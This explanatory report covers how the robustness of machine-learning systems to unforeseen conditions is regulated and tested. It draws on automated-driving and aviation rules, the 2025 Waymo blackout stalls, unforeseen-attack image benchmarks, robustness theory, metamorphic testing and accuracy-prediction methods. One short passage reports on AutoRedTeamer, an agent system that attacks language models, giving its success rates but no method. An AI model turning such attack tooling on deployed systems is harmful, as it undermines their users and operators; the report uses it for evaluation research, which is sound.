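The basic requirement, in the summary given by Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), is that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. UNECE's *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists the evidence that a manufacturer must provide:

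- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks;
- results from simulation, test tracks and real roads;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can safely do the whole driving task;
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use.

The forum's co-chair for this work explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (UNECE, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This suits a task whose hazards nobody can list in full, because a fixed set of tests covers only the situations in it, and makers can tune their cars to pass. But a safety case can omit the same hazards as a test list. The European Union's existing approval rules for fully automated vehicles, also on EUR-Lex, have a similar weakness,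 because they require documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios" and somebody has to decide which scenarios are relevant.

Monitoring is the part most likely to reveal hazards everyone overlooked, if the right events get reported. *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026), by the engineering association SAE, points out a gap in reporting. A manufacturer has to report a car that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to, but the text SAE reviewed required no report if the car reached that condition and stopped in an unsafe place.

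### Evidence for machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) focuses more on how developers build the model. Its concept paper covers the operational domain of the whole system separately from the ODD of the machine-learning part.

For example, a landing aid might use a neural network to find the runway in a camera image. Its operational domain might be daytime approaches to paved runways in at least 5 km of visibility. The network receives only pixels, so its developers have to translate those conditions into ranges of brightness, contrast, and runway size and angle in the image. They then have to show that the training and test data cover those ranges.

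EASA asks for evidence that the system works safely and reliably within its declared domain. This includes robustness tests, performance monitoring, control of software changes, and checks on how developers selected and labelled the data. The evidence must also connect to the aircraft's safety assessment.

This chain of evidence can fail at the translation step. If the developers overlook that wet runways reflect light, their data can cover every range they specified and still miss ordinary landings in the rain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on this step.

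EASA's scheme is at an earlier stage than the UN rules. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the first proposal covers AI that assists people or works with them, and EASA planned a second for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Under the first proposal, a person is still involved and may notice that something is odd. The UN rules also cover cars with nobody ready to take over, so their makers need evidence about how the car stops by itself.

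### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many other uses that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Permitted ways to achieve this include backup systems and fail-safe plans.

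The article also requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to guard against biased outputs feeding back into later training. Systems must be protected against attacks, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to mislead the model. Providers must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not limit its resilience requirement to listed situations, but it sets no test for unlisted ones and no numerical threshold. The Act's article on risk management requires providers to analyse "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks. A provider that overlooked a hazard may therefore have to argue that the hazard was not foreseeable.

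Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed this to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts.

The article's robustness requirement does not yet have a harmonised standard, meaning one that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. When a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. Europe has adopted an earlier part of the ISO series on neural networks, but adoption alone does not create this presumption. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers have to justify their own interpretation of "appropriate".

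Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, so Article 15 affects their makers only indirectly. EU lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write rules for those sectors. EASA presents its proposal as a response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 15.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had planned for dark traffic lights. According to Waymo (2026), a filing to California's utilities regulator, the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. In uncertain cases, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may proceed, and waits for the answer.

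This worked for several hours. Signals began failing around noon, and Waymo reports no notable trouble with dark signals until about 5 p.m., when the cars' requests for confirmation rose well above their usual volume. Remote workers took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

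Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it. These figures don't give a failure rate for dark signals, because congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops, according to Waymo.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of the consequences. Officials identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers phoned Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

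Waymo says that it introduced its confirmation procedure during its early deployment and that the procedure had worked in smaller outages. The company had not adequately planned for many cars requesting help at once.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why scale matters. Suppose 800 cars share 40 remote workers, and each request takes half a minute. The workers can answer 80 requests a minute. If each car asks once per 20 minutes of driving, about 39 requests arrive each minute, and most cars wait little longer than the half minute. If each car asks once per four minutes of driving, the workers can't keep up, and the queue grows until 480 cars are stopped at any moment, for about six minutes each. A test with one car at one dark traffic light would show a delay of half a minute in both cases.

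One car meeting a dark signal was thus a known scenario and, by Waymo's account, usually a safe one. The danger came from the fleet as a whole, which a catalogue of scenarios for a single car would not include. Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the operator treats each car as independent.

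Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in requests also delayed answers on the backup channel, the hotline for emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response, SFMTA reports.

Waymo called the combination of circumstances a "novel challenge". The city replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen, whatever companies call them. The city has the better argument. Waymo had not planned for the surge, but it knew how its cars behaved at dark signals and could have estimated the load from a large outage.

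Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo's accounts of the day do not mention this, and it remains unclear whether lost connections were one cause of the problem. If some cars did lose their connection, hiring more remote workers would not have helped them.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about unlit traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests for help. Both measures are for another blackout. An earthquake that left the power on but covered the streets in rubble could overload the remote workers without triggering either. San Francisco has asked the regulator for broader preparation through emergency plans that scale with the size of the fleet and joint exercises to test them.

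## How can a test stand in for changes its designers did not think of?

Protection against one kind of change can fail against another. For example, Waymo's alert for unlit traffic signals may be no use in an earthquake. To measure how well protection carries over, assessors can withhold some kinds of change from the developers, let the developers prepare the system for the rest, and then test it on the withheld kinds.

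### Holding out a family of change

Suppose the makers of a speech recogniser know of four types of distortion: background noise, echo, compression and dropouts. They train a model on recordings with the first three and test it on recordings with dropouts. They can then repeat this, holding out each of the other types in turn, to get four scores, each for a type of distortion absent from the training data.

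The assessors have to keep the whole family of changes out of both training and development. If a model trains on mild echo and is tested on strong echo, the test only presents a stronger form of a change the model has already seen. If the developers check the model's score on recordings with dropouts after every revision and keep the version that scores best, they are fitting the model to dropouts, even if no training recording contains one.

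The model has never seen dropouts before this test, but the assessors had to think of them to include them. Applying the score to a change nobody anticipated still means assuming that the change resembles dropouts, and the test doesn't measure whether it does. Sampling theory can't justify that assumption, because nobody can draw families of changes at random from all those that might ever occur. Ten thousand recordings with dropouts still cover only one family.

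### A score for unforeseen attacks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, applied this design to attacks on image classifiers. In each attack, a program adjusts a distortion step by step to make the classifier fail, while keeping the distortion's strength within a limit. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked images.

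Most research on such attacks uses a mathematical norm to limit the changes to an image. Under the L∞ norm, no colour value of any pixel may change by more than a set amount. The L2 norm limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Kang, Sun and colleagues released code for ten attacks in the project's first version. Six use a norm to limit changes to the pixels or to the compressed image file, and the others warp the image or add fog, snow or a textured pattern.

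Strengths of fog and of warping have no common unit. According to OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), the AI company's summary of the work, the researchers took the widest range of strengths at which people could still recognise the image, and calibrated it on models with adversarial training. On one collection of small images, for example, they doubled the strength until even a model trained in this way got fewer than 40% right. Their score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), compares a model M with defences that knew the attack A in advance:

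UAR(A, M) = 100 × Σₖ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σₖ ATA(A, εₖ)

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack A at strength εₖ, and ATA is the accuracy that adversarial training against A achieves at that strength. If a model's accuracies at six strengths add up to 210 points and the ATA values add up to 420, its score is 50.

Without any defence, a classifier scored an average of 14.0 over six held-out attacks. Training against L2 attacks raised this to 50.7, so the protection carried over to a fair extent but was still only about half as good as knowing each attack beforehand. Training against L∞ and L2 attacks together took twice the computing power and reached only 50.9. OpenAI reports that as researchers strengthened a model's training against L∞ attacks, its resistance to attacks under a related norm, L1, first rose and then fell.

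The later version of the benchmark has nineteen attacks. Eight are for testing, and developers may use the other eleven to tune their defences. The new score, UA2, is simply the average accuracy under the eight test attacks:

UA2(M) = (1/8) Σ_A Acc(A, ε_A, M)

It no longer divides by the performance of an informed defence, so its values cannot be compared with UAR values. The main results use a medium strength, and the researchers ran a study with human viewers to check that the images keep their meaning at that strength. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, after three kinds of training.

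| Training | Unaltered images | Average of eight attacks | JPEG attack | Wood-grain attack | Kaleidoscope attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ attacks | 54.5% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 23.9% | 0.7% |
| Against L2 attacks | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 19.4% | 0.3% |

L2 training helped a lot against the JPEG attack, which makes many small numerical changes to the compressed image, but hardly at all against the kaleidoscope attack, which lays coloured shapes over the picture. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 20 points.

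The best model that Kaufmann and colleagues tested, DINOv2, learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images and averaged 27.7% accuracy on attacked images. Another large model, a ConvNeXt-V2, averaged 19.2%, although its accuracy under the usual L∞ attack was zero, which would have put it at the bottom on the usual measure of robustness. Even DINOv2's accuracy is far below what a safety assessor would accept.

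Averages over attacks also overstate how well a model would withstand an attacker who picks the most damaging one. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes the benchmark MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) report in *Position* that the best defence kept 3.3% accuracy under its worst attack.

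### Starting from models that have seen most of the web

Developers now rarely train an image classifier from scratch, and instead adapt a model that someone else trained on a large collection. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 240 ways of doing this on six datasets. Each model was trained against one type of L∞ attack, then tested on twelve attacks and eleven common distortions, such as snow and blur. Four of the attacks had the same L∞ limit as the training, so they were not really held out. Convolutional networks, an older design, often did best when they had first been trained on large labelled collections. The largest models had about 90 million parameters, which is small by current standards, so the ranking may not hold for bigger ones.

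A large original training set can undermine the test, because it may already contain a family of changes that assessors held out of the adaptation. Researchers used to measure robustness to unfamiliar conditions with ImageNet-C, a set of photographs to which a program adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the same defects. A model trained on LAION may therefore do well on ImageNet-C because its training data included similar defects.

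Li and colleagues designed six distortions that the web is unlikely to contain. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. They applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 photographs in 16 classes and tested 58 models. They also showed distorted images to 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, although people had outperformed models in earlier comparisons of this kind.

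The evidence that these distortions are new to the models is mixed. On a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, LAION-C scored about 70 when compared with LAION, and ImageNet-C scored about 40. Li and colleagues also cite the models' lower accuracy on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence. They set the highest distortion strengths so that either people or a reference model could only guess, so accuracy may be lower because the images are hard, not because they are unfamiliar.

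To be more certain that a distortion is absent from the web, assessors have to make it stranger, which also makes it less like anything a camera is likely to record. The novelty doesn't last either, because once a benchmark is public, its images can end up in the next collection of web images.

### What theory can promise about a stronger attacker

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) define the problem mathematically in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In their paper, it is a rule N that gives, for each input x, the set N(x) of altered versions the attacker may submit. The developers train against a source threat model S, but the real attacker has a target threat model T, where S(x) is a strict subset of T(x), so the attacker can make every alteration the developers prepared for and others they did not.

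Let L_N(f) be the expected loss of model f when the attacker picks the worst version in N(x), and L̂_S(f) the loss that the developers measure on their own data. The difference between the real loss and the measured one has two parts:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)]

The first part comes from preparing for the wrong attacker, and its size cannot be estimated from data on the attacks in S. The second part is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more data.

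To bound it, Dai and colleagues split the model into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier that reads the list. The variation of h is the furthest apart an attacker can push two versions of the same input, on average:

V(h, N) = E[ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ], with x₁ and x₂ in N(x)

Their theorem then gives

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσ V(h, T)

where ρ and σ limit how steeply the loss and the classifier can change. If no permitted alteration moves the features far, the extra attacks can't do much damage.

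Developers cannot compute V(h, T) because they don't know T. The theory therefore assumes an expansion function s such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h that training could produce. Suppose the input is a single number and h multiplies it by a. If S allows changes of up to 1 either way and T allows up to 3, the variations are 2a and 6a, so s(v) = 3v. Developers who halve a also halve the variation under attacks they have never seen.

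An expansion function does not always exist. If S contains only the unaltered image, every model has zero variation under S, but its variation under T can be any size. Dai and colleagues prove that the function exists for linear feature extractors and norm-limited attacks, but leave open whether it exists for neural networks. They also warn that the bound can be loose.

Their experiments show that accuracy depends heavily on which unseen attack is used. A classifier trained against L2 attacks got 66.7% right under those attacks. When the attacker could also recolour the image, accuracy was 66.5%, but when the attacker could warp it instead, accuracy fell to 0.8%. Penalising variation during training raised accuracy under warping to 34.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 3 points. With all the attacks available at once, the model trained this way got only 11.8% right.

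Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, proved a related bound that doesn't require T to contain S. The bound adds up how far each of two attacks can move the model's outputs, so one term still depends on the unseen attack. They no longer expect a single round of training to be enough. In their scheme, defenders set a loose tolerance for the period just after someone discovers a new attack, and a stricter one that an updated model must meet when the period ends. But a model updated by training only on the new attack tends to lose its resistance to older ones.

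### Checking answers without knowing them

Unlike all these tests, metamorphic testing does not need images with correct labels. It checks whether a model's outputs before and after a change to the input satisfy a rule, called a metamorphic relation. The change can even alter the correct answer, as long as the tester knows how the answer should change.

For text, imagine a program that reads prescriptions and outputs the daily dose. One prescription says "take 2 tablets of 250 mg three times a day", and the tester changes the 2 to a 4. Whatever the correct dose was, it must now be twice as large:

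dose(changed text) = 2 × dose(original text)

Outputs of 1,500 mg and 3,000 mg satisfy the relation. If the program outputs 1,500 mg and 2,500 mg, at least one answer is wrong, but the tester can't tell which. A program that ignores "three times a day" outputs 500 mg and 1,000 mg, so it passes the test even though both answers are wrong.

For images, take a detector that draws a box around each pedestrian. If the tester mirrors an image of width W, each box should move to the mirrored position:

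new left edge = W − old right edge, and new right edge = W − old left edge

If an image 640 pixels wide is mirrored, a box that ran from pixel 100 to pixel 180 should run from 460 to 540, give or take a few pixels. The same relation would be wrong for a road-sign classifier, because a mirrored "turn left" sign means "turn right". Someone has to check that each relation holds for the task.

The tester has to foresee the change, but not the inputs it is applied to. An operator can mirror every image that its cars record, including scenes that nobody would have thought to test. If the detector finds a person on a carnival float in one version and misses the same person in the other, the operator has found a failure without anyone having to think of carnival floats. If the detector misses the person in both versions, the test does not detect the failure.

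### Letting programs write the tests

A program can also generate new cases along with their correct answers. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which mathematicians turn olympiad problems into templates. Each template replaces the numbers in a problem with variables and includes a short program that computes the answer, so testers can generate as many variants as they want. Early trials produced variants that systematically misled models including GPT 5.2 and Gemini-Pro. The competition considers only problems that a model solves in their original form, so testing on the originals alone would have missed any failure on the variants.

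The computed answers need checking too. The sample template asks for m + n, where m/n is a length in a triangle written as a fraction in lowest terms. Its program tries only denominators below 1,000. For sides BC = 20, CA = 25 and AB = 9, which meet the template's stated constraints, the exact length is 17,280/6,989, so the correct answer is 24,269. The program cannot find that fraction and would return a different sum. Unless the organisers filter out such cases, the test would mark a model's correct answer as wrong.

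Templates vary only what their writers decided to vary. Language models can propose changes more freely, and *A Local Agentic AI Framework* suggests using them to do this for driving scenarios. *Auto-ART* reports on AutoRedTeamer, a system of two AI agents that attacks language models and keeps a record of which attacks worked. Its attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that a judge counts as successful, was 20% higher than that of earlier methods, at 46% lower cost.

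A generator can have a higher success rate than a fixed list without finding any new kinds of failure. Suppose a fixed list of 500 prompts exposes 20 failures of six kinds, and a generator's 500 prompts expose 60 failures of four kinds. If all four kinds were among the six, the generator has found nothing new despite having three times the success rate. A fair comparison would give both methods the same budget, group the failures by kind, and count the kinds that only the generator found. The olympiad variants come closer than AutoRedTeamer's success rate to showing that a generator finds what fixed lists miss, although they show only that a model's success on a known problem was fragile. Neither result shows that a generator can find a type of situation that no person had considered. A language model learns largely from what people have written, so it may well overlook the same situations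 they do.

### Attacks and accidents

In *Robustness of Machine Learning Models Beyond Adversarial Attacks*, Scher and Trügler (2022) object to using attacks to measure robustness to natural change. A common measure is the distance from an input to the nearest altered version that changes the model's answer. An attacker searches for that version, whereas sensor noise produces it only by chance.

Suppose noise shifts an input in two independent directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. For one input, the model's answer changes beyond a straight line 2 units away. For another, it changes everywhere outside a circle of radius 2.5 centered on the input. The distance measure ranks the first input as less robust because it is closer to a changed answer. But noise changes the answer in only 2.3% of cases for the first input, compared with 4.4% for the second, because noise can cross the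 circle in any direction.

Scher and Trügler propose to measure the probability of a changed answer directly:

P = ∫ p(x′) · 1[f(x + x′) ≠ f(x)] dx′

Here p(x′) is the probability density of a perturbation x′, and the bracket equals 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't. In practice the tester draws many perturbations from p and counts how often the answer changes. On two small datasets, one of flower measurements and one of radar signals, this method and the distance measure ranked some test inputs in a different order.

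The objection holds for natural change, and it applies to more than distances. Kaufmann and colleagues found that results under their attacks correlated with results on ImageNet-C's ordinary distortions when the attacks left out the step-by-step adjustment, but looked more like results under norm-limited attacks when they included it. A model with a low UA2 score could therefore still perform well in real snow.

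However, the proposed replacement is harder to use for unforeseen situations because somebody has to specify p, the probability distribution over changes. On the flower data, a different assumption about the noise gave different robustness estimates. A worst-case search needs only a set of permitted changes, not their probabilities. If a model could be proved to withstand every change in the set, it would also withstand any natural changes in that set.

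Scher and Trügler seem too pessimistic in also expecting their sampling method to fail for inputs with many features, such as images. With 10,000 draws, the standard error on a probability of 4.4% is about 0.2 percentage points, however many features the input has. Images are difficult because realistic perturbations are hard to describe and rare failures may not appear in the sample. To test the effect of raindrops on a lens, assessors could take a few thousand photographs through wet lenses and count the model's errors. They need an adversarial attack only if someone might arrange the drops on purpose.

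## Do scores in familiar conditions predict performance in unfamiliar ones?

Taking a few thousand photographs through wet lenses and labelling them is slow. Assessors could skip this work if a model's ordinary test score predicted how well it would do in the rain. The ordinary score predicts performance very well under some changes in conditions, but under others the models with the best ordinary scores do worst.

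### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, ranging from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on data from its training distribution and on data from a different one, then plotted one accuracy against the other. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell close to a straight line.

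The line appears most clearly on the probit scale, which stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%. With Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, a for the slope and b for the intercept:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b

CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 is a later test set whose makers closely followed the original procedure. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted a = 0.768 and b = −0.287 for this pair. These values predict that a model that gets 90% right on CIFAR-10 will get about 76% on CIFAR-10.2, and one that gets 95% will get about 84%.

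The table gives R² for some of the pairs that Miller and colleagues tested. R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy, on the probit scale, that the line accounts for.

| Familiar data | New data | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A new test set collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
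| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Longer training, more data or different settings moved models along the line but not off it.

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models look for tumours. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. Gaussian noise was another exception, but R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs.

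That result fits a simple theory in the same paper, in which the inputs of two classes form two round clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and moves their centres in a random direction. For linear classifiers, the accuracies then lie near a line with slope α/γ, and the deviations shrink as the number of input features grows. The theory assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the model, so it doesn't cover an attacker who picks a direction after studying the model.

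Fitting the line also requires labelled data from the new conditions. No such data exists for an unforeseen situation, so assessors would have to assume that a line exists and guess its slope.

### Gains above the line

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's accuracy in new conditions exceeds what the line predicts from its accuracy in familiar ones. For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the line predicts about 84% on CIFAR-10.2, so a model that scores 88% there has an effective robustness of about 4 points. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 84% on CIFAR-10.2 becomes more accurate on both, but its effective robustness stays at zero because it has only moved along the line.

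Developers often start from a model already trained on other data, hoping to get above the line. Miller and colleagues found that whether this works depends on the task. Models first trained on ImageNet stayed on the usual line after further training on CIFAR-10 or satellite images, although they moved up it. On photographs from wildlife cameras, they followed a different line from the one for models trained from scratch. ImageNet models that classified CIFAR-10 images without training on CIFAR-10 lay above the line.

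Effective robustness is useful for comparing training methods. A pass mark based on it also needs a minimum accuracy, as does one based on the drop in performance.

### Equal scores, different models

Several rules can fit the same training data, and a model may learn any of them. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model can score well on these X-rays by examining the lung or by looking for the tube. If it looks for the tube, it will miss the patients who need the model, because they haven't been diagnosed yet and have no tube.

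D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, use the term underspecification when the training data and the test score don't determine which model developers get, so which one they get may depend on chance. Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, cite an example with BERT, an early language model. Copies trained with different random seeds scored about the same on familiar sentence pairs but very differently on HANS, a test set designed to make superficial cues unreliable.

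Assessors need a test to distinguish models that have learned different rules, using cases where those rules give different answers, such as X-rays of collapsed lungs without chest tubes. They must already suspect that a model may be detecting the tube instead of the collapsed lung in order to build that test.

### When the better score belongs to the worse model

Teney and colleagues looked for cases in which models that score higher in familiar conditions score lower in unfamiliar ones. They took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each many times, with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did better on familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. They found this pattern on four of five other datasets, including one in which a language model sorts scientific abstracts by subject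 and the new abstracts come from a different period.

They also showed how earlier studies could have missed this. When they pooled all ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes, the downward slopes disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar scores in familiar conditions but very different scores in unfamiliar ones. A developer who always keeps the version with the best score in familiar conditions would also miss the versions that do better in unfamiliar ones.

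Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that errors in the training labels, combined with irrelevant input features, can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

### Benchmarks in which misleading cues still work

If misleading cues are common, we would not expect so many benchmarks to show an upward line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) attribute the pattern to flaws in the benchmarks. Suppose researchers test the collapsed-lung models at a second hospital, where doctors also insert the tube before the X-ray. The cue still works there, so the models that rely on it most do best at both hospitals, and the results fall on a line. This test does not show whether a model relies on the tube.

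The paper derives conditions under which a shift does expose such reliance, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears in those cases. The researchers audited leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for datasets in which some event, such as a pandemic, has broken the usual associations.

Benchmarks where scores in familiar and unfamiliar conditions fall along a line can still be useful, for example to a hospital that inserts tubes at the same stage as the benchmark hospitals. But a high score on them should not be treated as evidence that the model ignores misleading cues.

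Models that are more accurate in familiar conditions can be more accurate on a new test set as a whole but less accurate on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from another hospital system. Across models, accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on the new ones had a correlation of 0.86. A program then searched for new images on which the relation reversed, and found a subset of 55,000 with a correlation of −0.60.

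A search for subsets with a negative correlation is likely to find some even in random data, so the correlation was measured on models not used in the search, where chance patterns should not persist. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal. The reversal was much rarer in some datasets. In PACS, a collection of drawings and photographs, the largest clearly reversed subset had 250 of 3,929 images.

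### Estimating accuracy without labels

Operators can usually collect inputs from new conditions long before anyone labels them. Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate accuracy from such inputs by comparing several neural networks:

1. Measure how often each pair of networks gives the same answer on familiar data.
2. Do the same on unlabelled data from the new conditions.
3. Fit a line to the two sets of agreement rates, on the probit scale.
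4. Use that line to convert a network's familiar accuracy, for which labels exist, into an estimate of its new accuracy.

The method assumes that the line for agreement has the same slope and intercept as the line for accuracy. The two lines nearly coincide for CIFAR-10 with fog. For a network with 95% accuracy in familiar conditions, the agreement line gives 88% and the accuracy line gives 87%. The gap is larger for CIFAR-10.2, where the lines give 88% and 84%. When the agreement rates do form a line, Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 percentage points.

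On Camelyon17 neither agreement nor accuracy formed a clear line, so assessors can treat a scattered agreement plot as a sign not to trust the estimate. The match between agreement and accuracy is an empirical finding about neural networks, and it did not hold for other types of model, such as random forests. It could also fail for networks that share a mistake. For example, if every network relies on the chest tube, they will all classify an undiagnosed patient, who has no tube, as healthy.

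*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy in new conditions from a single model's confidence scores. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar cases above it equals the model's accuracy on those cases. The share of unlabelled new cases above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy in the new conditions. For example, suppose a model classifies 920 of 1,000 familiar images correctly, and its confidence is above 0.7 for 920 of the 1,000. If its confidence is above 0.7 for only 810 of 1,000 new images, its estimated accuracy on them is 81%.

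In the paper's experiments, this method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the share of cases with confidence above the threshold still matches the model's accuracy after the shift. This can hold even if individual cases don't match, because high-confidence errors and low-confidence correct answers can cancel out. The estimate will be too high if the new conditions cause more errors without lowering the model's confidence.

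No method of this kind can work for every shift, because none can detect concept drift. If a lender's model is 90% accurate in a normal year and 70% accurate in a recession, but the applications look the same in both years, the method must give the same estimate for both. It will therefore be wrong by 10 points or more in at least one year. To rule out such cases, assessors must assume something about how inputs relate to correct answers, and unlabelled data can't confirm that assumption.

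### Reweighting the test data they already have

Assessors can also estimate how much a score would worsen if the mix of cases in their labelled test set changed. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presents a method that searches for the subgroup of a chosen size with the highest average error. Assessors decide which variables' distributions may change and which must stay fixed.

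As an invented example, a diagnostic model makes 88 errors on 1,000 patients, an error rate of 8.8%.

| Patients | Number | Errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 65, no blood test | 480 | 12 | 2.5% |
| Under 65, blood test | 120 | 12 | 10% |
| 65 or over, no blood test | 320 | 40 | 12.5% |
| 65 or over, blood test | 80 | 24 | 30% |

If the whole patient mix may change, the worst fifth of the data consists of the 80 older patients with a blood test and 120 older patients without one. The error rate is 19.5%, but a hospital with this mix would have no patients under 65. If the age mix must stay the same, the worst fifth consists of 120 younger and 80 older patients, all with blood tests, and the error rate is 18%. The 80 older patients are 8% of the full test set but account for two-thirds of the errors in this subgroup.

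In general, let Z be the fixed variables, W the ones that may change, μ(W, Z) the average error for given values of both, and s the size of the subgroup as a share of the data. The worst-case error is

R = max over h of E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)] / s, subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = s

where h, between 0 and 1, is the share of patients with those values that the search selects.

Z must include whatever makes doctors order a test for the 18% to predict the error rate at a hospital that tests everyone. If doctors currently test the patients whose symptoms puzzle them, the model may do badly on tested patients because their cases are hard. In that case, testing the easy cases too would not raise the error rate to 18%.

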